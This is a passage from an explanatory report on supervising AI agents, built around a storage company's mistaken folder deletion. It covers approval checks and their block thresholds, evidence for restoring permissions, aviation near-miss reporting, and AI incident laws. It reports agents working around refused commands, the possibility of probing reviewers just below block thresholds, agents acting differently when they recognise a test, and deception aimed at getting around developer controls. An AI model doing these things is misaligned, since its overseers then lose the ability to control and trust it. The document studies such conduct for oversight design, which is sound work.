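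A more serious problem is that neither evaluation involved a job like this one. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not what the agent's tools return, so it can't distinguish an empty folder from a full one. Its default rules block mass deletion in cloud storage and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. If an agent's job is to tidy old folders, these rules could block correct deletions as well as mistaken ones. If the company then adds an exception for all deletions, the check no longer protects against this error. When the check missed dangerous actions, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, a mistake that an instruction like "tidy the storage" makes more likely.

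Making deletions reversible looks better than adding prompts in this example. If employees notice 90% of wrongly deleted folders within 30 days, the trash area saves about $44,000 a year, less the cost of storing the folders and restoring two or three of them. The expected loss falls to about $4,900. Prompts for every action would then save only about $660 and still use $6,700 in staff time, so the company should work out the value of a prompt after it has set up the trash area.

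If the company took deletion away from the agent and had employees do it by hand, 800 deletions at five minutes each would cost about $5,300, less than the 30,000 prompts would cost. But employees delete wrong folders too, so the company wouldn't save the whole $48,900.

### Automatic tightening within a session

Some agents tighten their own supervision when errors accumulate. If Claude Code's automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total during a session, the program pauses the check and asks the user instead. According to Anthropic, users cannot change either threshold. The automated check resumes once the user approves the action. Within a session, the total resets only when it reaches twenty.

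Before that point, each block comes back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. This keeps a mistaken block from ending a long task. It also gives an agent determined to do something dangerous several more attempts, and the thresholds limit how many.

The two thresholds catch different patterns. Wrong blocks aren't independent, because a check that lacks information about a company's storage service will block every attempt to use it. Three in a row are therefore more likely than the 0.4% rate alone would suggest. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the check lacks information about the user's systems, so three in a row are a good reason to ask a person but weak evidence that the agent has become dangerous. The limit of twenty catches problems that are spread out, though at the 0.4% rate a session with 5,000 reviewed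 actions would reach it through wrong blocks alone.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar rule. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex is interrupted after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. Old refusals drop out of the count, so scattered mistakes almost never trigger the rule. But an agent could attempt something dangerous in every tenth review indefinitely without being interrupted, since that adds up to only five refusals in 50. OpenAI also intends the rule to discourage Codex from gaming its reviewer.

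An agent's behavior after it reaches the limit depends on whether a person is available. Codex ends the turn. When Claude Code runs unattended with no way to ask for approval, it skips the blocked action and keeps working. It was originally designed to end the process instead. A company that leaves an agent running overnight should decide whether twenty blocks ought to stop the job, and set up its own alarm if so.

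These rules respond only to near misses that were blocked. The storage agent deleted the empty folder without being blocked, so the count would have stayed at zero even if the folder had been full. The rules also don't affect the next session. If the check blocks the same deletion twice a day for a month, the agent may never reach either limit, and somebody has to read the log and change the credential.

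### When tightening goes too far

A restriction that gets in the way of ordinary work gives people a reason to remove it. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of the coding agent Cursor who turned off its delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. If the protection had allowed deletions in one folder, the user might have left it on. In other reports, sandboxes blocked tests and builds, and the program offered to run each failed command outside the sandbox. After repeated offers, some users disabled the sandbox completely.

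Agents find alternatives as well. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after they refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was respecting the refusals. Refusing a command can mean "not this way" or "don't do this at all", and most prompts offer one button for both. If an employee refuses to let the storage agent delete a folder, the agent might reasonably try moving the files elsewhere, which would be just as bad if someone needs them where they are. The employee should state what must not happen and, if it matters enough, add a deny rule.

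Unnecessary prompts also make the necessary ones less effective. Suppose the storage company reacts to the deletion by requiring approval for renaming and copying files too, and its employees' catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, as the testers' did over a long session. The company would lose about $5,900 a year to harmful deletions that employees would otherwise have caught, plus the time spent on the new prompts. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the opposite approach, in which everyday low-risk actions go ahead inside a sandbox and only riskier ones stop for review.

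Lost work is easier to overlook, because nobody reports a task that an agent could have done but wasn't allowed to. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action refused about 6% of the actions their own tasks required, and in the group that wrote rules, "never" rules blocked another 11 required actions. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted the automated check complete about 25% more code changes, though early adopters may differ from other teams in other ways. To measure its own lost work, the storage company can log every refused request and have someone review a sample each month. If 19 of 20 refused deletions would have been correct, the restriction is mostly preventing useful work, and the company should narrow it to the folders where the agent made its mistake.

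## Deciding when to restore a permission

Suppose the storage company responded to the near miss by requiring approval for every deletion. Six months later, the agent has caused no further trouble, and employees are tired of approving deletions. Whether the agent should be allowed to delete without approval again depends on the evidence from those six months. The company will find that evidence hard to judge fairly unless it decided beforehand what would be enough.

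### Setting the condition in advance

If a company doesn't set a condition for lifting a restriction, the restriction can slow every deletion long after the company has fixed the problem. Someone who is busy may also lift it just because nothing has gone wrong lately. Claude Code users approve more actions automatically as they gain experience, so people can easily restore a permission without checking whether the agent has improved.

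A condition also keeps the company from repeating a test until the agent passes. An agent that makes one error in 1,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without an error. If the company runs that 3,000-task test 14 times and ignores the failures, the agent has a better than even chance of passing at least once.

A usable condition for restoring a permission specifies the permission, the version of the agent, the evidence required, who decides, and which events restart the process. The evidence can include confirmation that the cause of the near miss has been fixed, a replay of the near miss in a safe copy of the system, tests on varied situations of the same kind, and supervised use.

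### Repairs, replays and varied tests

The storage company might fix the cause by making the storage service block the deletion of any folder that contains files not marked as test data. This is easier to verify than a new instruction to the agent, because the check is a few lines of ordinary code.

The number of repairs means little by itself. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure in 50 years, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten. The company should therefore check how many of the wrong deletions in its log the repairs would have prevented.

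The company can test the repair by replaying the near miss in a copy of the storage, with and without the repair. If the agent deletes the full folder in 60 of 100 runs without the repair and in none of 100 with it, the repair almost certainly works on that task. If the agent deletes the folder in only 2 of 100 runs without the repair, 100 clean runs with it are much weaker evidence, because an unrepaired agent would have a 13% chance of the same result.

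Passing the replay doesn't show that the agent can handle a folder with a different name, or the same request in different words. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, shifted one language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The varied tests should change the folder names, the wording of the task and the kinds of files.

Difficult tests are useful for finding remaining faults, but they give a poor estimate of how often the agent will fail at work. Zhao compares them to driving practice, where an instructor keeps returning to the maneuvers a learner finds hard. The driving exam, by contrast, is meant to resemble ordinary traffic. To estimate the failure rate, the company can draw tasks at random from last year's log and run them on the copy.

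Supervised use exposes the agent to situations that a copy leaves out, such as an employee adding files to a folder while the agent is deciding whether to delete it. Reviewers miss so much that their approvals alone are weak evidence that the agent chose correctly, so someone should also look through the deleted folders afterward.

### How many clean tasks are enough

If an agent's true error rate is r, the chance that it completes n independent tasks without an error is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so after n tasks without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication, provided n is above 30.

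The company would need about 30,000 tasks without an error to show that the storage agent's error rate is below 0.0001. At 10,000 tasks a year, that would take about three years.

The manager's estimate gives a much lower figure of about 9,500 further clean tasks, or a little less than a year. The estimate was Beta(1.1, 1,498.9) after the deletion, and its average returns to the original 0.0001 when clean tasks have raised the sum of the two numbers from 1,500 to 11,000.

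The answers differ mainly because one is about an average and the other about an upper bound. After 9,500 clean tasks, the manager's best single estimate of the rate is 0.0001, but the true rate still has a 37% chance of being higher than that and a 5% chance of being above 0.0003. To be 95% sure that it is below 0.0001, the manager would need about 30,400 further clean tasks, close to what the rule of three requires. The administrator expected more errors from the beginning, and so would need 18,500 clean tasks for the average and 45,900 for the bound.

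Using the upper bound on an error rate can be less cautious than using the average. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a newborn who tested positive for a rare disorder after a screening program had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gave an upper bound of 0.00023 on the false-positive rate, while an average that included expert knowledge was 0.00007. The chance that the baby had the disorder came out at 1.8% with the bound and 5.3% with the average, so the "conservative" figure made the disorder look less likely. The storage company should likewise use the average when it calculates expected losses, and the bound when it promises a customer that errors are rarer than some limit.

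The company may not need a rate as low as 0.0001. If employees recover 90% of wrongly deleted folders from a trash area, an error rate of 0.001 causes about the same loss as a rate of 0.0001 would without a trash area. The company needs only 3,000 clean tasks to show that the rate is below 0.001.

### What failure-free operation can prove

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that a period without failures often justifies less confidence in software than people expect. For an observer with no earlier information, a system that has run for some period without failing has only a 50% chance of running as long again before its first failure. If an agent has completed 30,000 tasks without failing, such an observer should give it even odds of completing another 30,000 without failing.

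Littlewood and Strigini considered requirements such as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Testing can't establish that a system meets such a requirement, because even a billion failure-free hours would give only even odds of a billion more. Further confidence has to come from knowledge of how engineers built the system, and that knowledge requires its own evidence.

The storage company has a modest target by comparison and could run 30,000 tasks on copies in days instead of years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and note that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but doubts about the test equipment then limit what engineers can claim. For example, if the program that grades the storage agent's deletions misses one error in three, 30,000 tasks with no detected errors support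 a bound of 0.00015 instead of 0.0001.

The storage agent's record also includes an error. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, examine how much testing to require after a failure, using the example of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Showing with 99% confidence that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands requires 4,602 demands without a failure. One proposal was to fix any fault that appeared and restart the count from zero, but this ignores the failure as well as the earlier successes. Counting one failure raises the requirement to 6,635 demands in total, so software that fails on the 1,000th demand should handle another 5,635 without failing.

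By the same method, the storage agent, having made one error, would need about 47,400 tasks in total to show an error rate below 0.0001 with 95% confidence. It has done 500, so it needs about 46,900 more, compared with 30,000 if the company started the count again from zero.

Littlewood and Wright give no credit for the repair, because nobody knows how much of the failure rate the repaired fault caused. That is probably too harsh on the storage company if it can tell from its log and replays that the repair stops most wrong deletions. But the method also doesn't account for a repair that introduces a worse fault, which is a danger when the repair is a new instruction that might change how the agent handles other tasks.

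### Clean runs that count for less

If the company had forbidden deletions altogether, six months without an incident would be no evidence of how the agent handles deletions. Under an approval rule, the agent's requests show which folders it would have deleted. A request to delete the wrong folder counts as an error even when an employee refuses it. A clean record with the storage service's new check reflects both the agent and the check, so it is no reason to remove the check.

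A new model version makes the agent's old record weaker evidence. Suppose the provider replaces the model after the agent completes its 9,500 clean tasks, and the company gives the old record one fifth of its former weight. The manager's average is still 0.0001, but the 95% bound rises from about 0.0003 to 0.0005. A condition based only on the average would not reflect this change, so it should also require some clean tasks with the new version.

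Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, show that using the old system's estimated failure rates as the starting point for the new one is too optimistic, even for someone certain that the new one is more reliable. Suppose the old agent was equally likely to make no errors or to make an error in one task in 100, and an update cut the higher rate to one in 1,000. After the new version completes 1,000 tasks without error, using the old rates would give a 0.004% chance that it is faulty. The correct figure is 27%, because the update made the fault rarer and therefore harder to rule out.

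Collecting all the evidence again for every update is rarely practical. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) think it would probably be unaffordable for cars, and suggest starting with a reasonable expectation of safety and strengthening it with operating data. The storage company could rerun its replays and sampled tasks on each new version and require approval again for a short period.

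Old evidence also loses value when the agent's work changes. In a numerical example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an autonomous vehicle has completed 200 driving scenarios without failure in a new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from its old setting raises confidence in its safety only from 84.4% to about 89.9%, and further old scenarios add little more.

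An agent may behave differently in a test because it recognizes the test, so the copy of the storage should use realistic folder names and the instructions shouldn't mention testing. An agent may also mistake real work for a test, as a model apparently did with a police form in Philadelphia. The company can also compare error rates. If the agent chooses no wrong folders in 1,000 deletions on the copy but three in its first 100 supervised deletions, the copy is a poor guide to its real work.

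Agents use some permissions too rarely to build up enough clean runs to show a low error rate. Suppose the agent erases the data of departing customers 12 times a year. Showing an error rate below 1% would take 300 clean runs, or 25 years. But if each approval takes five minutes, approving all 12 deletions takes about an hour a year, so the company can keep the approval rule.

### A staged schedule

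A company can restore some of an agent's access without first proving that the agent will be safe for years. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) makes this argument about new aircraft. At first, regulators need confidence in only the first six months of flights by a small fleet. If those flights go well, they give regulators grounds for confidence in the next six months, with a larger fleet.

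*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how to calculate how much longer a system with a clean record can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds a chosen limit. The answer depends on the length of the record and on the probability, assigned before any operation, that the system is free of dangerous faults. With a limit of 5%, a starting probability of 82% allows as much new operation as the system has already completed. A starting probability of 92% allows five times as much, and one of 50% allows only a fifth as much.

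Bishop and colleagues consider such confidence plausible for simple safety mechanisms but not for complex systems that depend on machine learning. The storage company should therefore base its 82% on the new check in the storage service, not on a belief that the model has become more careful. It should also set this figure before the sampled tests, or it will count the same evidence twice.

The agent makes about 800 deletions a year. In this schedule, each stage on the real storage includes as many deletions as all the earlier stages combined.

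| Stage | Deletions | Approximate time | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled tasks on a copy | 100 | A few days | The agent can't reach the real storage |
| With approval | 100 | 6 to 7 weeks | An employee approves each deletion |
| Without approval, close review | 200 | 3 months | Someone checks the trash area daily |
| Without approval, lighter review | 400 | 6 months | Someone checks the trash area weekly |
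| Without approval, sampling | 800 | 1 year | Someone checks a sample every two weeks |

The 5% limit applies to each stage separately, assuming the earlier stages went well. Across all four stages on the real storage, the chance of at least one wrong deletion could be as high as one in seven. The trash area makes this risk acceptable, so the company should keep the trash area throughout, along with any rule against deleting invoices.

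The mix of folders should stay the same at every stage. If the agent began with obvious test folders and moved on to old customer projects, its early record would be weak evidence of how it would handle the harder work.

If the agent deletes a wrong folder at any stage, the company should return to requiring approval and look for the cause, even if the folder was empty. Bishop and colleagues note that in this method a single mishap destroys all the confidence built up so far. They consider that reasonable early on, when a safe system should have had no mishaps, but unsuitable for a large fleet that will eventually have some.

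The schedule measures each stage in deletions because time alone can be misleading. But 50 copies of the agent working at the same pace would finish the 200 deletions in the first stage without approval in less than two days, and employees might not notice a missing folder before the next stage began. The company should also set a minimum time for each stage.

### Expiry dates and evidence thresholds

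A fixed expiry date is easier to administer than an evidence threshold, but its effect depends on whether the restriction or the permission expires. If the restriction expires after 90 days, the agent regains the permission even if it has been idle or has asked to delete ten wrong folders. If the permission expires, the agent loses access until someone renews it. An expiring permission is the safer default, though employees may renew it out of habit.

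An evidence threshold ties the decision to what the agent has done, but someone has to keep count, and the agent may never reach it. It also has to specify how much evidence is enough. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*

A decision to restore a permission should account for how many attempts the agent's success rate is based on. A 2026 paper shows why, using automated landing systems that had to succeed at least 95% of the time. Approving a system whenever its observed success rate passed 95% led to overconfidence near that limit, because it ignored how few landings the rate might be based on. Similarly, a storage agent with 50 clean deletions has an observed error rate of zero, but by the rule of three its true rate could be as high as 6%.

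A threshold and a review date work best together. The company can require 100 clean deletions under approval and also set a review for three months away. If the agent has reached the threshold by then, it moves to the next stage. If it has made only 15 deletions, the approval rule stays in place, and someone has to choose between paying for more tests on the copy and keeping the rule for good. Keeping the rule is probably cheaper when there are so few deletions to approve.

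## Collecting near misses across users and organizations

The storage company could wait years to see its agent make a rare error. Many other companies run the same model, and copies of a model share its flaws. A near miss at one company is therefore evidence about the agents at all of them, but it helps only if somebody collects it.

Suppose a fault makes the agent delete a folder's backups along with the folder once in 100,000 tasks. A company whose agent does 10,000 tasks a year has about a 10% chance of seeing this in a given year. A hundred such companies would see it about ten times a year in total. But there is a 63% chance that no company would see it more than once that year, so each affected company could reasonably dismiss its case as a fluke. Someone with all ten reports would recognize a pattern.

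Pooling also shortens the wait for evidence of safety. One company needs about three years to complete the 30,000 clean tasks that would show an error rate below 0.0001. A hundred companies together could complete them in 11 days if they used the same version of the model with similar instructions and tools.

Companies can pool data on the error rate, r, more easily than on h, the chance that an error does harm, because h depends on each company's folders and backups. Each company should therefore work out h for itself.

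### The near miss before TWA Flight 514

Aviation built its system for sharing near misses after a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, through cloud and turbulence. The crew descended to 1,800 feet before it was safe, and the aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The approach chart did not show the altitude limits clearly, and the crew had misunderstood the air traffic controllers' terminology.

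Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) recounts that the pilots described the ambiguous chart through United's new anonymous reporting program. United warned its other pilots and notified the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. But there was no established way to get such a warning quickly to pilots at other airlines, including TWA.

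### Confidentiality and limited immunity

The FAA announced a national reporting program in May 1975, but pilots had little reason to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline pilots' union insisted that the reports not go to the FAA. The FAA turned to NASA, which had no power to punish pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, while the FAA pays for it and grants the immunity. Linda Connell, who directed the system, said in General Aviation News (2012) that asking people to speak openly and then prosecuting them would "doom it from the beginning".

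A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA a form with their name on a detachable strip. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter for details. NASA returns the strip as a receipt, removes whatever could identify the people involved, and destroys the original report. NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, but it sends alerts to organizations that can, such as an airport with confusing runway markings. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 2,068,784 reports and 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, about one alert for every 280 reports.

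The immunity has limits, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of the rules during the previous five years.
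- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

The FAA may not use the report itself to punish anyone, but it can still investigate a violation it learns about another way.

The system therefore protects people who report a near miss, but NASA gives investigators the names of people who report an accident. This difference makes practical sense whichever event was riskier, because investigators will examine an accident anyway, while a near miss may remain unknown unless someone reports it. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* adds that near misses are far more frequent and that their crews can explain what happened. Someone who survives an accident may be too afraid of the consequences to admit an error.

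Removing identifying details also removes information. Until 1995, the ASRS database omitted the make and model of the aircraft. If a report about an agent left out the model's version, tools and permissions, another company couldn't tell whether its own agent had the same fault. A shared reporting system for agents could leave out company and employee names but would have to keep the technical details.

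### Why the reports cannot measure frequency

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. Reports rose because more people learned about the system and came to trust it, and because the amount of flying changed, not because flying became 22 times as dangerous. In 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the airline fleet, reports fell from 107,879 to 65,656.

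NASA would receive 100 reports whether pilots made 1,000 errors and reported 10% of them or made 200 errors and reported half. The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to work out trends. It adds that most of the accounts are unverified and that some people report mainly to reduce their own culpability.

A single report can still establish that a hazard exists. The United crew's report only had to show that a competent crew had misread the Dulles chart, not how often pilots misread it.

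Companies that run agents could measure frequency better than ASRS can, because their logs record successful tasks as well as errors. Suppose ten companies each check a random sample of 2,000 deletions and together find 12 wrong ones. Their estimated error rate would be 0.06%, and it wouldn't depend on anyone's willingness to report.

### Is there a fixed ratio of near misses to accidents?

Safety managers have often wanted to use counts of near misses to forecast accidents. The best-known ratio comes from *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), in which H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. In 1969, Frank Bird studied about 1.75 million accident reports and found that for each serious injury there were 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and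 600 incidents with no visible harm.

A fixed ratio implies a fixed value of h. On Heinrich's figures, one accident in 330 causes a major injury, so h would be about 0.3% everywhere. This is implausible because h can change while the agent stays the same. If the storage company had no backup, about 90% of its agent's wrong deletions would destroy something, which is nine harmful errors for each harmless one. If the company sets up a trash area from which employees recover 90% of the wrongly deleted folders, h falls to 9%, and there are about ten harmless errors for each harmful one. The ratio has changed by a factor of about 90.

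Fred Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, notes that nobody can check Heinrich's original figures because his records are not available. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and fatal accidents*, found the opposite of what those figures suggest: deaths in Finnish construction tended to be more frequent when reported non-fatal accidents were less frequent. Barnett and Wang (2000) found no sign that US airlines with more non-fatal incidents had higher passenger death rates, and the correlation was slightly negative. Reporting may explain part of these results, since an organization whose staff report every minor incident will record more incidents and may be safer as a result.

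There is better support for the more modest claim that minor events can help identify dangerous workplaces, even though no single ratio applies to all of them. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, analyzed 13 years of data from more than 25,000 US mining sites and found that sites with more of the less serious injuries were more likely to have a death.

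Minor events are better evidence about serious ones when the two share causes. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers were reassured by a low rate of personal injuries. But most personal injuries, like falls and cuts, have little to do with what makes a refinery explode. The storage company could make the same mistake by treating a drop in misnamed files as evidence that its agent had become less likely to use a stray credential. Wrong deletions of empty folders are much better evidence about wrong deletions of full ones, because both have the same precursor.

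### Which near misses airlines learned from

Even an industry that collects near misses may learn from only some of them. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Its statistical model compared each airline with its own record at other times, so lasting differences between airlines could not explain the result.

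Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses, but only when it was obvious that the danger was serious. This matches the hurricane experiments, where a harmless near miss made people less careful unless they also learned of conspicuous damage.

The study can't fully separate how obvious a danger was from how easy it was to fix. A cabin fire, for example, is alarming and simple to trace, while a confusing procedure may be neither. Either way, an airline that acts only on near misses that look frightening will neglect many others. The deletion of an empty folder hardly looks frightening, and the storage service probably recorded it as a success.

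### The Potomac collision

The Potomac collision shows that collecting near misses is not enough. On the night of January 29, 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional passenger jet collided over the Potomac River near Washington's National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the river that passed under the approach to runway 33.

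NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US accident investigators, shows that the helicopter route left little room below landing jets. A helicopter flying over the eastern shore at 200 feet, the route's maximum altitude there, would pass about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach to the runway. The gap was smaller further from the shore. The collision happened at about 278 feet.

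Several systems had recorded close approaches for years. Price (2026) presented the main figures to the investigators' board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.

| Source of data | What it recorded near the airport |
|---|---|
| Written reports | More than 18 close calls a year between airplanes and helicopters |
| Cockpit collision alarms that tell a pilot to climb or descend | 15 a month |
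| An automated FAA system for assessing risk | 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically |
| An FAA system based on radar and other tracking | 65.6 encounters a month within 1,000 feet and 5.6 within 500 feet |
| The same tracking system, for Route 4 | 49% of helicopters exceeded the altitude limits at least once |

The monthly counts of encounters differ by a factor of 70 because they use different distances, as close encounters had no standard definition. An early figure of 15,214 "close proximity events", which FlightGlobal and other outlets reported, conflicted with later estimates. Close approaches near the airport were still common under every definition. Anyone comparing agents across companies will have the same difficulty with definitions until the companies agree on what counts as a wrong deletion.

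Most of the organizations involved saw only part of the evidence. The Army's reporting system contained no near misses for the area. The Army also didn't monitor flight data from its helicopters, so it didn't know how often they flew too high. The airline, PSA, required its pilots to report the strongest collision alarms, but the equipment suppresses those alarms below 900 feet, so the rule didn't cover conflicts close to the runway, where the aircraft had the least room.

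The FAA had much more of the data. In 2022 it introduced a process for investigating patterns of risk, but withdrew it for revision after three months. The FAA also did not adopt changes to Route 4 that a working group on helicopter operations had proposed. According to Price, staff in the FAA's air traffic organization feared retaliation for raising safety issues. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concludes that the FAA did not analyze the data sufficiently or act in time.

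Controllers routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of airplanes by sight, and the long record of harmless encounters may even have made this seem safer. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, explains that controllers came to expect the practice to work because it so often had, which made a failure harder to notice. On the night of the collision, the helicopter's instructor pilot twice told the controller that he had the jet in sight.

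The 75-foot gap was measurable before the crash, and the working group had already raised its concerns, although some of the danger may look clearer in hindsight. The FAA restricted helicopter traffic immediately after the collision and removed that section of Route 4 from its charts six weeks later. The NTSB lists among the probable causes the FAA's failures to review the available data regularly and to act on recommendations.

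The storage company could make the same mistake on a small scale by logging every wrong deletion and never reading the log. It can guard against this by setting a rule in advance. For example, after three wrong deletions in a month across all its teams, a named manager would have to change the agent's permissions or explain in writing why not.

### Registries of agent failures

Public collections of agent failures contain few near misses. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 487 attacks, failures and security flaws disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Each record includes a source and a supporting quotation, and the registry separates real harm from demonstrations of possible harm.

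In 92 of the records, an AI system failed without any attacker. Of these failures, 87 caused real harm and only five did not. Harmless failures become public much less often than harmful ones, so these figures don't mean that 95% of agents' errors do damage. If one error in ten did harm, 87 harmful errors would come with about 780 harmless ones, and almost all of the harmless ones would be missing from the registry. Kumar and colleagues note that people also seldom report safeguards that worked.

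For the same reason, the registry can't show which permissions are safest. Among the records where a generative AI system acted, real harm occurred in 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents but only 8% of those involving agents that needed approval. This gap is weak evidence for approval prompts, because 23 of the 25 records involving agents that needed approval describe flaws or demonstrations that researchers disclosed, and such records rarely involve real harm whatever the agent's permissions.

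The registry is more useful for designing tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. In every test, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, so an agent could pass them all and still delete the wrong folder when no attacker is involved. The registry's creators work for a company that sells security products for agents, but readers can check the records against their sources.

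Even detailed news reports usually omit the information another company most needs. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't establish whether a safeguard held or failed. A useful report about the storage agent would include the precursor, the model's version, the permission involved and what prevented the harm. It would also include the number of deletions the agent had made, so that others could estimate a rate.

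### Proposals for reporting systems

No single party has all of this information. In the storage example, the company knows what the folder was for, the storage service has the record of the deletion, and the model's developer may know whether other customers have had the same problem. Wei and Heim, who compared reporting systems in nine US industries, suggest several reporting channels for different groups. The FAA, for example, runs at least eight voluntary programs for different kinds of aviation workers. Wei and Heim also find that independent AI incident databases lack support from industry and government, and often lack the details needed to learn from an incident.

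Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts about what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They recommend describing the whole sequence of events, including the agent's messages, tool use and any changes to its memory. Such a record may contain customers' data, and attackers could target the system that stores it. The storage company might therefore share a short summary widely and give the full log only to an investigator.

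Another problem is deciding which reports deserve attention. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose an eight-step procedure for deciding when an incident needs an international response. One step groups small incidents that share a root cause, which would combine the reports from the ten companies that each saw a backup deleted once. Another sends an alert if a near miss reveals a fault that affects other systems. When they tried the procedure on ten cases, the near-miss step caught an exposed database on a platform for agents, but the procedure discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, even though they had classed it as a near miss.

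### Which laws reach events without harm

Current AI laws mostly require reports after harm, and they apply to companies that build AI systems more than to companies that use them.

| Law or bill | Who reports | Events without harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models | Mostly excluded |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models | Included if a model deceives its developer to get around controls |
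| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Probably the same as in California |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Would include deception, loss of control and unauthorized access to a model |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Organizations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services | Near misses included, but reporting them is voluntary |

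According to Gomez and colleagues, an event must have led to harm to be a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. Pustozerova and colleagues give August 2, 2026 as the start date of the reporting duty for high-risk systems. An amendment has postponed the main requirements for those systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

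California's SB 53 treats the theft of a model as a reportable incident only if physical harm follows. Deception by a model can be reportable without harm, but only if the model used it to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Gomez and colleagues identify this as the only reporting trigger in either SB 53 or the EU AI Act that clearly applies without confirmed harm.

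New York modeled its amended RAISE Act on California's law, so the same exception probably applies. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management, says developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. From 2028, the state will publish an anonymized annual summary of the incidents.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026, would go furthest in requiring developers to report near misses. Three of its four reporting triggers require no harm, and one of them, loss of control over a model, might cover an agent that escapes from a test environment and does no damage. As introduced, the bill would also override state laws on incident reporting, including those in California and New York.

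NIS2 is the broadest of these laws because it covers both near misses that were stopped and those that were avoided by chance. Organizations must report significant incidents but may choose whether to report near misses. Under the directive, a voluntary report must not create obligations the organization would not otherwise have had.

None of these laws would require the storage company to report the empty folder. That is reasonable, since no regulator could use a separate report on every mistaken deletion. But it means companies share minor near misses only if they choose to.

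### When a report costs a team its access

People are less likely to volunteer reports if they are penalized for them. Suppose ten teams at the storage company each have four near misses a year and report 60% of them, so the company learns of 24. The company then starts withdrawing deletion rights from the agent of any team that reports one. If the teams respond by reporting only 10%, the company learns of four. A manager who looks only at the total would think near misses had fallen by 83%, although the agents make as many errors as before.

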